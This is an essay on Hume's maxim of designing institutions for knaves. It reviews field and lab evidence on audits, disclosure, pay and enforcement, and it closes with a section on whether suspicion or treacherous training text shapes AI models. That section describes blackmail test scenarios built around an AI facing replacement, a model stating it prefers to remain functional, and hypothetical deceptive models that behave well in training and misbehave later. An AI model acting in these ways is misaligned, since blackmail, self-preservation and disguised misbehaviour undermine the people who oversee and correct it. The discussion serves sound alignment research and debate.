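The political scientist Dan Honig, who has studied motivation more directly, calls officials *mission motivated* if they share their agency's goals even when nobody monitors or rewards them. Such officials are close to willing persons. *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education* (Honig 2022) contrasts "Route X", which relies on monitoring and incentives, with "Route Y", which supports staff in using their own judgment.

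He doesn't recommend Route Y everywhere, because he expects it to help more where staff are mission motivated or could become so, and where monitoring misses much of the work or pushes effort in the wrong direction. A passport office can monitor its work by counting the passports it issues, but a school that monitors test scores may get higher scores without better teaching.

In a presentation of his book *Mission Driven Bureaucrats*, Honig (2024) reports that mission motivation and empowering management rise and fall together. He compares each agency with itself over time, so permanent differences between agencies, such as a health ministry and a tax office, can't explain the link. But a popular new director might improve both at once, and contented staff may rate their managers and themselves generously.

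Honig also reports, from more than 3.8 million individual observations in five countries, that mission-motivated staff tend to stay where they can have an impact and leave where they can't. This changes who works at an agency, as in the invented agency. It hurts the agency, but it isn't crowding out. A nurse who leaves a rigid public hospital for a charity is as public-spirited as before, so society hasn't lost her virtue.

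In an essay for *Be the Solution*, from the Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre at a Pakistani university, Honig separates this effect from management's effect on people who stay. He finds evidence in several settings that supportive managers increase the motivation of existing staff by giving them autonomy, building their competence and connecting them with the results of their work. In one example from the presentation, Judy Parfitt recalls efforts in South Africa to win over long-serving white Afrikaans-speaking employees. She says most came to identify with the purpose of "creating a better life for all". That would be crowding in, though the evidence is a manager's memory of her own success.

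This is the best field evidence that distrustful management can leave an agency with fewer willing people, but it is much weaker evidence that such management turns willing people into knaves. Honig thinks empowerment-based reforms work better than compliance-based ones, but he adds that hardly anyone has studied the question.

### Random audits in Brazil

Mayors are closer to the people Hume had in mind. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Because some municipalities were drawn more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares places with and without an earlier audit, a difference decided only by chance. A summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, gives a sample of 1,949 municipalities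 between 2006 and 2013.

An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made subsequent legal action 20 percent more likely. Most of the corruption remained, but the 8 percent is a net figure, so it already accounts for any honest mayors who began to steal because audits had embittered them. The audits therefore reduced corruption on balance, though they would not have shown any loss of ordinary goodwill.

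Choosing towns by lottery may have helped, since mayors had no reason to feel singled out. The result is therefore weaker evidence about audits in which the auditor picks the targets.

Corruption could have fallen because mayors behaved better or because voters replaced the worst of them. Avis and colleagues estimated a model of how politicians weigh the risks of corruption. They concluded that most of the reduction came from mayors behaving better because they perceived a greater threat of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8 percent figure depends mostly on the lottery.

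This study supports the knave principle more clearly than any other study of politicians here. It offers less support for Kogelmann's view, because restraint based on fear of prosecution should fade if prosecutors lose interest.

### Publicity with the wrong audience

An audit exposes misconduct to people who can punish it. Publicity works similarly, but its effect depends on what the audience wants.

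In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested how publicity affects delegates in Vietnam's National Assembly, where delegates can question ministers but the Communist Party controls who may stand for election. An online newspaper published profiles of randomly chosen delegates, describing their work in the assembly. On average, the profiles did not improve delegates' performance. In provinces where more people used the internet, and so could read the profiles, delegates with profiles took less part in debates and were less likely to be re-elected.

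Publicity was meant to make delegates more conscientious, but it made some of them less so. These delegates had good reason to be careful, because the people the assembly was supposed to question also controlled the reward. If the party punishes critics, publicity makes criticism more dangerous, and a willing delegate may go quiet without becoming any less public-spirited. The result therefore supports Hume's critics less than it first appears to.

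The finding is also less secure than a simple comparison of delegates with and without profiles. The researchers chose at random which delegates got profiles, but they could not do the same for which provinces had more internet users, and those provinces differ from the others in many ways. In *Sunshine Works*, a 2013 comment for the World Bank, Anderson disputes the conclusion that publicity did harm.

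People in democracies also differ in what they approve of in officials. In *Outside Income as a Signal*, Neisser and Wehrhöfer (2026) studied a reform that made members of Germany's federal parliament disclose what they earned from other work. They used tax returns to compare these members with members of state parliaments, whom the reform did not affect. Federal members increased their outside income by 24 percent, although disclosure was supposed to discourage outside work or at least make it embarrassing.

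The rise came mainly from members who were probably on the political right. In a survey experiment, right-leaning voters took outside income as a sign of competence and hard work, while left-leaning voters associated it with weaker representation. Conservative members could therefore use the disclosure form to appeal to right-leaning voters.

The German result fits Hume's account of the party man, who also behaved worse in front of people who approved. Bowles could call it an effect of information, but publicity changed what members could gain from voters, and the study did not show that their motives got worse. A member who earns more from a law practice is not necessarily a knave. The result suggests that anyone who expects publicity to shame officials should first find out what the public considers shameful.

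### Pay and the people who apply

Three recruitment experiments bear on Brennan and Hamlin's suggestion that lower pay might attract better representatives, although the recruits were junior public workers. They tested whether an appeal to private interest drives away public-spirited candidates, which would lower w before anyone started work, but none of them tested a constraint.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a drive to recruit public workers for poor municipalities in Mexico. Each recruitment site was randomly assigned one of two salaries to announce, 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted abler applicants who were no less inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer, even in remote or unattractive places. Dal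 Bó and colleagues estimated the elasticity of labour supply at about 2, so a salary 10 percent higher would bring in roughly 20 percent more workers.

Candidates for a public job have a reason to sound public-spirited in a test, and the study did not follow them into their posts to see how they worked. An experiment in Zambia, reported in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), did follow recruits into their posts. The government was creating the job of community health assistant, and Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied how it was advertised. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, the recruitment material emphasised benefits to the community in some districts and career prospects in the others.

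The career material attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, as Frey might have feared, but the difference existed only among the less talented. The extra applicants who were good enough to get the job were more talented than those they displaced and just as prosocial. Once at work, they provided more services and brought more people to health facilities, and child malnutrition was 25 percent lower in the areas they served. An effect that large is more plausible given that two new assistants more than doubled the health staff of an average community.

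This hypothetical example shows how a district's applicant pool can get worse without the recruits getting worse. The first row describes the people who apply when the advertisement is community-minded. A career advertisement also attracts the two groups in the rows below. The district hires the ten most talented applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Prosocial | Share prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
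| Drawn by the community advertisement | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Added by the career advertisement, less talented | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Added by the career advertisement, highly talented | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone under the career advertisement | 100 | 64 | 64% |

The share of prosocial applicants falls from 80 to 64 percent, but eight of the ten recruits are prosocial, the same number one would have expected before the fall. If the district had drawn names by lot, it would have hired six or seven. This supports Brennan and Hamlin's general view that selection matters but undermines their advice about low pay, because a government that can test candidates properly has less reason to keep the job unattractive.

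In 2012, BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting village women in Uganda as community health promoters. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) ran a recruitment experiment covering 4,863 potential applicants and varied what the women heard about likely earnings. Higher figures attracted 36 percent more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill, but they discouraged prosocial candidates, by 13 percentage points. Those candidates stayed longest and performed best.

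Deserranno argues that women took higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. This is Bowles's information mechanism, here affecting who applies. The women who were put off did not become less generous, but the programme still lost them.

The kind of reward may explain why Uganda differed from Zambia. Novelty alone can't, since the Zambian post was new as well. BRAC's promoters earn money by selling health products to their neighbours, so high earnings may have made the job sound like shopkeeping. A career in Zambia's health ministry doesn't suggest profiting from the village. If so, private rewards repel people willing to serve mainly when the rewards seem to come at the public's expense, which is a narrower danger than Frey describes.

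*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study of disease surveillance in Sierra Leone, found that pay and community monitoring made a difference to the work, while attempts to change who was recruited achieved little. The monitoring result is some evidence against Frey's point about closeness, because community monitors are close to the people they monitor.

### Disclosure rules and who runs for office

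The nearest equivalent of a recruitment test for politicians is a rule that candidates must disclose their finances. Szakonyi (2018) counted such laws in 161 of 175 countries. They look like ordinary constraints on knaves, but they can also screen knaves out, because a candidate with something to hide may decide not to stand.

In *Indecent Disclosures*, Szakonyi (2021) measured the effect of a new disclosure requirement that reached some Russian municipalities before others because they hold elections at different times. Across 25,724 elections, the requirement reduced the number of incumbents seeking re-election by about 25 percent and the number of candidates with suspicious financial histories by 10 percent. Szakonyi compares the rule to a personal audit because it gives journalists and prosecutors something to investigate. Unlike the Brazilian audits, it changed who ran for office before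 voters had any say.

Whether this improved the pool depends on how many willing people also stayed away. Suppose 60 willing people and 40 knaves would have stood, and disclosure deters four of the knaves. If it deters none of the willing, their share rises from 60 to 62.5 percent. If it also deters six of them, because they don't want their savings reported in the newspaper, 54 willing people and 36 knaves remain, and the share stays at 60 percent. The fall in suspicious candidates is encouraging, but there was a larger fall in incumbents, and it is unclear how many of those who gave up were honest.

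Gianmarco León-Ciliotta and Lukas Kleine-Rueschkamp, writing for VoxDev in 2019, found that recall referendums in Peru can keep politicians in check but, when badly administered, can discourage good candidates from entering politics. This doesn't refute Frey, who prefers referendums on laws, not on whether to dismiss a mayor. But it shows that a constraint can drive away able people even when citizens apply it.

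Indian candidates for state and national office have had to disclose their assets since November 2003. Some incumbents left politics, and voters became more likely to re-elect those who stood again. Fisman (2018) takes this as a sign that self-selection produced better candidates, "at least in the eyes of the public". He warns that it is too early to know the long-term effects, because politicians may get better at hiding their wealth as they adjust to the rules. The rule would then stop deterring knaves but still discourage honest newcomers who value their privacy.

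## Whether distrust becomes self-fulfilling over time

If a disclosure rule keeps honest newcomers out of politics for twenty years, knaves will make up a larger share of politicians than they did at the start, and the rule will look more necessary than it did when parliament passed it. This is the most serious form of the charge against Hume's maxim, because the harm a constraint does would appear to justify the constraint.

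### A constraint that comes to justify itself

Suppose a town's officials fit the earlier figures, so that a constraint cuts each willing official's work from 10 units to 6 and raises each knave's from 0 to 5. If w is the share of willing officials, average work per official is 10w with trust and 5 + w with the constraint. The constraint raises the average only when w is below 5/9.

| Share willing (w) | Work per official with trust | Work per official with the constraint |
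|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

If the council imposes the constraint when w is 0.6, perhaps after a scandal, and w falls to 0.5 over the next ten years, a council that weighs its options honestly will then keep the constraint. But the town now gets 5.5 units per official, down from 6.0.

A fall in w creates this kind of trap only if w starts above 5/9 and ends below it. If w fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the constraint would have done a great deal of harm, but repeal would still help immediately. If w fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the constraint would have been right all along, because even after the fall it yields 5.3 units, more than the 5.0 that trust would have yielded at the start.

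The town can escape only if w recovers after repeal. If w never recovers, repeal is a mistake. If it rises by one percentage point a year, the town does worse than before for the first five years and needs about ten to make up the loss. A council that faces an election every four years would see only losses before the next vote.

A council that measures w at 0.5 under the constraint can't tell from this alone whether it is in a trap. Perhaps w was 0.5 all along and the councillors who imposed the constraint were right. To find out, the council would need a measure of w from before the constraint, or from similar towns that never had it. It would also need to know which came first, because an earlier decline in honesty could have prompted the constraint. As with Kogelmann's claim about habit, the measure should come from conduct that the constraint doesn't govern.

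### Why half-hearted enforcement may be the worst kind

A rule could lower w by making knaves more successful than honest people. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied this possibility with a game about contracts. A buyer decides whether to make a contract with a seller. If she doesn't, each gets 50 cents. If she does and he keeps the contract, each gets 150 cents. If he breaks it, a court may or may not enforce it. If the court enforces it, she still gets 150 cents and he gets 120, because he pays the legal costs. If it doesn't, she gets 20 cents and he gets 250.

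Honest sellers always keep their contracts, while knaves do whatever pays better. The table gives expected earnings at the three levels of enforcement in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment.

| Chance of enforcement | Knave's earnings if he breaks the contract | Buyer's earnings from dealing with a knave | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 237 cents | 33 cents | Buyers refuse known knaves |
| 50% | 185 cents | 85 cents | Buyers accept everyone, and knaves cheat |
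| 90% | 133 cents | 150 cents | Knaves keep their contracts |

With weak enforcement, a buyer loses by dealing with a knave, so she looks for an honest seller. Honest sellers get the contracts, and knaves earn only their 50 cents. With middling enforcement, she gains even from a seller she expects to cheat her, so she no longer cares whether a seller is honest. Knaves then earn 185 cents and honest sellers 150. With strong enforcement, all sellers behave alike and earn the same.

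Like Brennan in his model of the court, Bohnet and colleagues assume that the more successful type gradually becomes more common. Weak enforcement therefore crowds in honesty, moderate enforcement crowds it out, and strong enforcement does neither. With these payoffs, the range that crowds out honesty runs from 23 to 77 percent.

In the model, a society can become trapped into depending on enforcement. When all sellers are honest, a buyer and seller earn 300 cents between them. After years of middling enforcement, all sellers are knaves and the pair earns 270 cents. If a reformer then cut enforcement to 10 percent, buyers would refuse every seller and the pair would earn only 100 cents. The reformer would probably conclude that society had needed the courts, although buyers and sellers had earned more before they relied on them.

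But honest sellers prosper under weak enforcement only if buyers can recognise them. Bohnet and colleagues show in an appendix that if signals of character are too unreliable, knaves earn more than honest sellers even when enforcement is weak. The argument for less law therefore applies better to a lender who knows the village than to voters choosing among strangers.

In the experiment, 154 people at two universities played nine rounds. The chance that a contract would be enforced was 10, 50 or 90 percent in the first three rounds, depending on the group, and 10 percent for everyone in the last six. In the groups whose members changed partners at random, sellers kept 41 percent of their contracts in the fourth round and 77 percent in the ninth. Over those six rounds, 33 sellers switched from breaking contracts to keeping them, and only four behaved in a way the theory did not predict.

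This supports the prediction but not the explanation behind it. The players were anonymous, so buyers could not pick out honest sellers, and according to the model, knaves should have done better. Sellers may have kept contracts because everyone saw the group's results after each round and sellers wanted buyers to keep trusting. That would explain the improvement in the middle rounds, but not why it lasted into the final round, when there was no future trust to protect.

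The result was also weaker than the 77 percent figure suggests, because about half the buyers still refused to make a contract in the last round. More encouragingly for anyone hoping to escape a trap of distrust, the groups' different histories mattered less over time. A few rounds of moderate enforcement did some damage, but most of it wore off within the hour.

### What parents teach their children

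Nine rounds gives people very little time to change their values. *The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini 2008) models a slower process, in which parents decide how much effort to put into teaching their children to be honest.

In this model, strangers and neighbours meet at random and choose once whether to cooperate or cheat. Everybody gets some satisfaction from cooperating, but it is weaker towards people who are socially distant, and it fades faster in some people than in others. In the simplest case, where being cheated costs as much as cheating gains, a person cooperates with anyone up to the distance

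y = ln(S/T)/k.

S is the satisfaction of cooperating with someone very close, T is the expected gain from cheating, and k is how quickly the satisfaction fades. Better enforcement lowers T.

In an invented example, S = 8, T = 2, and k is 0.5 for a scrupulous child and 1 for an unscrupulous one. "Local" enforcement covers distances up to 2.2, and each improvement cuts T to 1.

| Enforcement | Unscrupulous child cooperates up to | Scrupulous child cooperates up to | Gap |
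|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Better locally | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Better at a distance | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Better everywhere | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Scrupulous parents want their children to act as they would themselves. But teaching takes effort, and it changes a child's behaviour only in dealings where a scrupulous child would cooperate and an unscrupulous one would cheat. If a clan or a local boss makes even unscrupulous children behave well towards their neighbours, there are fewer such dealings and parents teach less. If courts begin to protect dealings with strangers, honesty becomes less of a sacrifice for scrupulous children, so there are more such dealings and parents teach more. When enforcement improves everywhere, the number of such dealings grows in this example, but they involve more distant people, whom parents care less about, so parents could teach either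 more or less.

Tabellini thinks of local enforcement as informal, like that of the Sicilian mafia, and of distant enforcement as the work of the law. On that view, good courts make people more honest, so his model does not imply that parents always teach honesty less when the state enforces it better.

Tabellini's model does contain a self-fulfilling trap, but it comes from too little enforcement rather than too much. In the model, citizens vote on how strictly the state should police dealings between strangers. Scrupulous voters want enforcement to be as strict as possible, while under certain conditions unscrupulous voters prefer it lax because they gain from cheating. Suppose a fifth of children turn out scrupulous without any teaching, and scrupulous parents raise their own children's chances by 70 percentage points under strict enforcement but only 50 under lax enforcement. If 61 percent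 of citizens are scrupulous at the start, the majority votes for strict enforcement and the scrupulous share rises towards 67 percent. If only 42 percent are, the majority votes for lax enforcement and the share falls towards 40 percent.

Frey and Bowles could accept this result, since neither wants to abolish the courts. But it means that a society full of knaves is not in itself evidence of too much distrust in its past, because a history of weak law could have produced the same society.

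### The descendants of a well-run kingdom

The best evidence that a state can reduce honesty over centuries comes from Central Africa. In the early seventeenth century an outsider named Shyaam united a group of villages into the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The kingdom had police, taxes, juries and courts of appeal, and a council that could veto the king's orders. The neighbouring Lele people had migrated to the region with the central Kuba groups and shared much of their culture, but they lived across a river and never had a central state.

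*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) tested descendants of both peoples and of neighboring peoples who now live in the city of Kananga. They all live under the same laws today, so differences between them are more likely to reflect what they learned at home.

In one test, each person sat alone in a tent with 30 banknotes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black sides and three white. For each note, she decided in her head which colour stood for her and which for someone else, rolled the die, and put the note in the matching envelope. Nobody could catch her cheating. But a group that followed the rule would give away about half the money, an average of 1,500 francs per person, so the researchers could estimate how much the group cheated.

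| Comparison | People | How much less the Kuba gave | The same, adjusted for age, sex and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Kuba and all neighbouring groups | 499 | 112 francs | 88 francs |
| Central Kuba and Lele | 105 | 141 francs | 165 francs |
| Bushong (the kingdom's core group) and Lele | 82 | 140 francs | 210 francs |

People in both groups cheated, but the Kuba cheated more. If each person had either followed the rule or kept everything, the unadjusted figures would imply that about 65 percent of the Lele and 56 percent of the central Kuba were willing to follow it. That gap of about nine points is close to the ten-point fall in the town example, although the Kuba difference had almost four centuries to develop.

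In another game, where people divided money in private and could pocket some of it, 8 of 80 Kuba stole (10.0 percent), compared with 16 of the 419 other people (3.8 percent). The number of thieves is small, but theft is much closer to knavery than the reduced generosity that most experiments on control measure. The Kuba were about as generous as the others when they were free to divide money as they liked, so respect for rules, rather than generosity, seems to have weakened.

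Lowes and colleagues also asked which qualities children should learn at home. Four of the eleven on their list concerned rule following, such as obedience and responsibility. The share of these four that Central Kuba respondents chose was about 16 percentage points lower than the share the Lele chose. The difference for four unrelated qualities, such as imagination, was smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that parents stopped teaching what the state already enforced. The researchers found no sign that wealth, colonial investment or recent migration explained the results.

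To connect this finding with Tabellini's model, Lowes and colleagues treat dealings within the kingdom as local. That is reasonable, but Tabellini treats law as the main protection for distant dealings, and the kingdom's several levels of courts presumably made it safer to deal with strangers. If they did, the model could also have predicted that the Kuba would become more honest.

The study also gives little support to the idea that distrust weakened honesty. The Bushong held a disproportionate share of government posts and had the most reason to regard the state as their own. If resentment had crowded out honesty, the Bushong should have differed less from the Lele than other Kuba did, but they differed at least as much. The kingdom seems to have weakened private honesty by making it less necessary, which could happen even if its rules insulted nobody.

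It is even less clear that the kingdom was a mistake. The anthropologist Mary Douglas found that the Bushong produced more and lived better than the Lele, who had more quarrels and violence. A founder might accept a ten-point fall in w for peace. Since nobody measured honesty in 1620, we can't tell whether the kingdom's courts were worth having from the start or became necessary only because people came to rely on them.

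The study covers only one state, however many people took the tests. That state's courts, taxes and economic growth arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lowes and colleagues acknowledge that other research finds greater honesty where institutions are better. They suggest that honest peoples may be more likely to build good institutions, which would hide any harm the institutions do. They may be right, but the Kuba may also be unusual.

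### What people do when the rule has gone

Unlike historians of the Kuba, experimenters can remove a rule and see what happens. Bowles describes an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues in which an incentive greatly increased contributions to a common fund. People who later played without the incentive gave 26 percent less than people who had never had it. In Haifa, too, parents kept collecting their children late after the day-care centres withdrew their fine for lateness.

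The 26 percent shortfall is what a critic of Hume would predict, because it appeared after the rule had stopped influencing anyone directly. But it might reflect a change in expectations rather than values. Someone who has watched others contribute for a reward may expect them to stop when it ends, and give less herself to avoid being the only one giving. Bowles himself doubts that experiments lasting a few hours can reveal how preferences change, because he thinks people acquire them slowly, more as they acquire an accent.

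Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, found that good conduct could also outlast the rules that encouraged it. Their 96 subjects first played many rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. In one version, partners usually stayed together for several rounds, so a player who cheated lost her partner's future cooperation. In the other, partners usually separated after one round, and cheating earned more. People learned to cooperate in the first version and to cheat in the second.

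Afterwards each person received some money and could give part of it to a stranger, who had no say. Those who had learned to cooperate gave 22.7 percent, and those who had learned to cheat gave 9.5 percent. In an online repetition with 237 people, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 percent. The online recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, so the givers were not repaying them for good treatment. In a separate experiment, people who had played the cooperative version were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness.

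This is the best experimental support for Kogelmann's view that practice under the right rules can form a habit. But the habit was mostly limited to people who relied on intuition. The earlier game made no significant difference among the 31 people who correctly answered every question on a test designed to catch hasty thinkers. If that holds outside the laboratory, a legislator who thinks carefully about each vote may be harder to train than one who acts on instinct.

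The two experiments make different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Falkinger and colleagues compared people who had lived under an incentive with people who had not. Peysakhovich and Rand compared a setting that rewarded cooperation with one that rewarded cheating, so some of the difference they found may come from harm done by the second setting. They also used no fines or inspectors. In the cooperative setting, each player depended on her partner's choices and could see the partner choose to cooperate. Cooperation under an incentive is weaker evidence of goodwill. A second legislative chamber, whose members have to bargain with one another repeatedly, resembles the cooperative game more than an audit does.

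### The legacy of an empire

Eastern Europe has a historical counterpart to the Kuba. The border of the Habsburg Empire once ran through what are now single countries, where people on both sides have shared the same formal institutions for about a century. *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2011) compares people who live close to the old border. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trust the courts and police more, and both are less corrupt there. The difference did not appear at the imaginary borders the study also tested.

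One former state seems to have left behind more cheating, and another, the Habsburg Empire, less corruption. These findings are compatible, because Lowes and colleagues compared a strong state with no state, whereas Becker and colleagues compared the Habsburg administration with those of its neighbours. Becker and colleagues suggest that Habsburg officials left this legacy because they were well respected and close to the people they governed. That fits Feld and Frey's view that the conduct of officials matters more than the number of checks. But the comparison doesn't show whether Habsburg rule was more or less distrustful than its neighbours', so a founder can't use it to decide how many checks to write.

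Trust in the police is also different from honesty when nobody is watching. People may trust the police simply because officers take fewer bribes. Citizens who expect honest officials may then refuse to pay bribes, which makes it easier for the next officials to stay honest. Good conduct could sustain itself like this, just as bad conduct can when people expect corruption, even if the citizens are no more virtuous than their neighbours across the old border.

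The length of the Habsburg legacy suggests that repealing a harmful constraint may not undo its damage quickly. The town in the example recovered its losses in ten years because w rose by a full point each year. If expectations about courts and police can outlast an empire by a century, a real town might take much longer.

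## The argument that suspicion could shape an AI model

The Kuba may have taught their children less about honesty because the kingdom's courts already enforced it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn much of their conduct from earlier generations, through an enormous body of writing. Some of the writers predict that AI will deceive people and escape their control. Some researchers worry that training a model on such predictions, or treating it as a suspect in other ways, could help produce the conduct they fear. This worry resembles Frey's criticism of constitutions for knaves, except that AI developers build the models they distrust.

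### How a model gets its dispositions

Training begins with *pretraining*. A developer feeds the model passages from books, websites and computer code, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and how they would act. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author who can write a vast range of characters, including fictional robots.

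In *post-training*, the developer uses conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the model's weights to make some of the Assistant's replies more likely and others less likely. Some of this training is meant to instil values such as honesty. In another part, the developer sets problems in mathematics or programming and reinforces whatever leads to correct answers.

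Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think post-training mostly refines the Assistant using characters the model learned in pretraining. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply, and they expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character in general. They are unsure how complete this account is. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, adds that longer post-training could make models less like characters.

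*Visibly adversarial training* is training that reveals to an AI model that its developers expect it to misbehave. A monitor that reads the model's output but leaves no trace in the model's training material is not visibly adversarial, however little the developers trust the model. Suspicion only has to change which replies training makes likely, and the definition does not require the model to feel insulted.

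### Where suspicion could enter

Suspicion could reach a model through text that describes AIs as treacherous, through instructions and tests that treat the model as a suspect, or through rules given without reasons. Evidence for one route is not evidence for the others.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind writing as TurnTrout (2025), argues in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some readers replied that a capable model would find out about deception anyway. Turner answers that he is concerned with what a model tends to do, whatever it knows. Training a model on more mathematics than code doesn't hide code from it, but may still make it more mathematical.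 The nearest human case is Sliwka's conformist, who copies what he believes is normal among people like him.

Turner also finds it suspicious that researchers observe misbehaviour that so closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may mostly find what they look for. He calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

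Stories do seem to supply some of the details. One Claude model, completing a half-written sentence about its secret goal, named paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. But filtering out such stories might leave the motive in place. Bronson Schoen, replying to Turner, mentioned an analysis of which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to remain functional. The most influential text featured HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the next was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake.

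The argument about tests comes mainly from *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025). It argues that developers created the Assistant from a very thin description and left models to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about chatbots. If so, whatever a developer shows a model helps shape the character. In one kind of test, researchers plant documents for a model to find, suggesting that a company is about to replace it and that an executive is having an affair, and then watch for blackmail. The scenario is so much like the plot of a thriller that it is easy to guess what the AI is expected to do.

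In comments on the essay, nostalgebraist recommends treating the character with respect and "reasonably bounded" trust, and being honest with it about how it came to exist. nostalgebraist also recommends that developers stop describing training as a way to make a being that already exists more compliant, because that description makes it natural for a model to portray its training as coercion. A person who kept saying that her parents had raised her to be "helpful" and "harmless" would worry her friends.

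Tariq Ali and a co-author raise the related possibility that a model may repay good and bad treatment in kind, even if it feels nothing, because it imitates human writing, which is full of people who do this. They suggest studying what treatment makes each model more cooperative and then providing it consistently. They admit that the results would be hard to interpret, since a model trained to please may express gratitude the way a fast-food worker says "my pleasure" because the job requires it.

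Testing a finished model does not change its weights. An accusing instruction may change how the model behaves in that conversation, but the effect does not carry over to the next one. This is like the temporary effect that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, in which an incentive changes the situation without changing people's motives. The effect lasts only if the developer trains on the results, or if somebody publishes them and a later model learns from the published text.

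In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and try to explain the rules they keep. They think a few well-understood rules combined with good judgment generalize better than "unexplained constraints", because training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. For example, if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, it might generalize to "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself".

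In the transfer game, an agent who faced a minimum drew a conclusion about the principal, whereas here the model would draw one about its own character. The example is hypothetical, though, and its rule concerns self-protection and is not an accusation against anyone. A rule that treated the model as dangerous might generalize in a worse direction, but Askell and colleagues do not make that further claim in this passage. They also keep firm rules for cases where errors would be severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

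One reader of nostalgebraist's essay describes how penalising a model for mentioning a bad example might do harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies, and later models learned about it from the internet. If a developer penalised every mention of Sydney, the model would probably still know about it, and might learn from the penalties to conceal things. The reader would prefer a model that can discuss what Sydney did and explain how it differs from Sydney.

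### Whether later training outweighs the stories

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, responds to critics who told the group, which had published a scenario of AI takeover, that such scenarios could cause what they describe. The group considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's values. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and very little like a robot in a film. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write online lack. Even its faults, such as flattery, seem to come more from what developers rewarded than from what the model read.

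The group expected this influence to grow. It cited an analysis suggesting that training on reasoning problems would rise from between 1 and 10 percent of computing to half by 2026, though it admitted it knew of no formal argument that a share of computing is a share of influence. It added that one more story makes little difference among thousands, and that developers could filter stories out if they did matter. The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Turner also wants developers to test remedies such as filtering, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote that he agreed with Turner's claims, provided nobody took them as a reason to stop discussing the danger.

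Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to nostalgebraist, made a similar point with a toy model of one good and one bad character. He argued that more discussion of misalignment might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or roughly fourfold, but that post-training applies vastly more pressure than that. Another reader answered that post-training can only act on differences that show up during training, and that many characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well there.

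Adding a third character, who behaves well throughout training and misbehaves later, makes the reply clearer. Suppose treacherous text makes both bad characters four times as likely relative to the good one (a shift of two bits), and post-training then nearly eliminates open misbehaviour. The starting figures are invented.

| Character | Little treacherous text, before → after post-training | Much treacherous text, before → after post-training |
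|---|---|---|
| Good | 96.0% → 99.0% | 85.7% → 96.0% |
| Openly bad | 3.0% → 0% | 10.7% → 0% |
| Bad, but well behaved in training | 1.0% → 1.0% | 3.6% → 4.0% |

Post-training removes the openly bad character in both cases, as Hubinger would expect. But it cannot separate the good character from the disguised one, because both give the same replies, so the risk of a disguised character stays about four times as high. How much this matters depends on the initial risk, since an increase from one in a million to four in a million would hardly change anything. Real training may also weigh characters in a less orderly way.

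A scenario by the AI Futures Project includes a model that developers have rewarded mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks. The model treats everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must. It has become a knave without anyone suspecting it of being one. If this is the main danger, developers should worry more about what they reward than about what they appear to expect.

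But the group's reply addresses Turner's worry about stories, not unexplained rules or tests whose results developers train on. Those affect a model during post-training, so the more post-training matters, the more it matters what they convey.

### Guarding against a model that may be misaligned

A model might be misaligned for reasons that have nothing to do with suspicion, and a developer who trusted it in order to spare its feelings could lose a great deal. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values, and that people need to be able to find and correct such values. Developers therefore use safeguards that assume a model may be misaligned, such as monitoring its actions and restricting what it can access.

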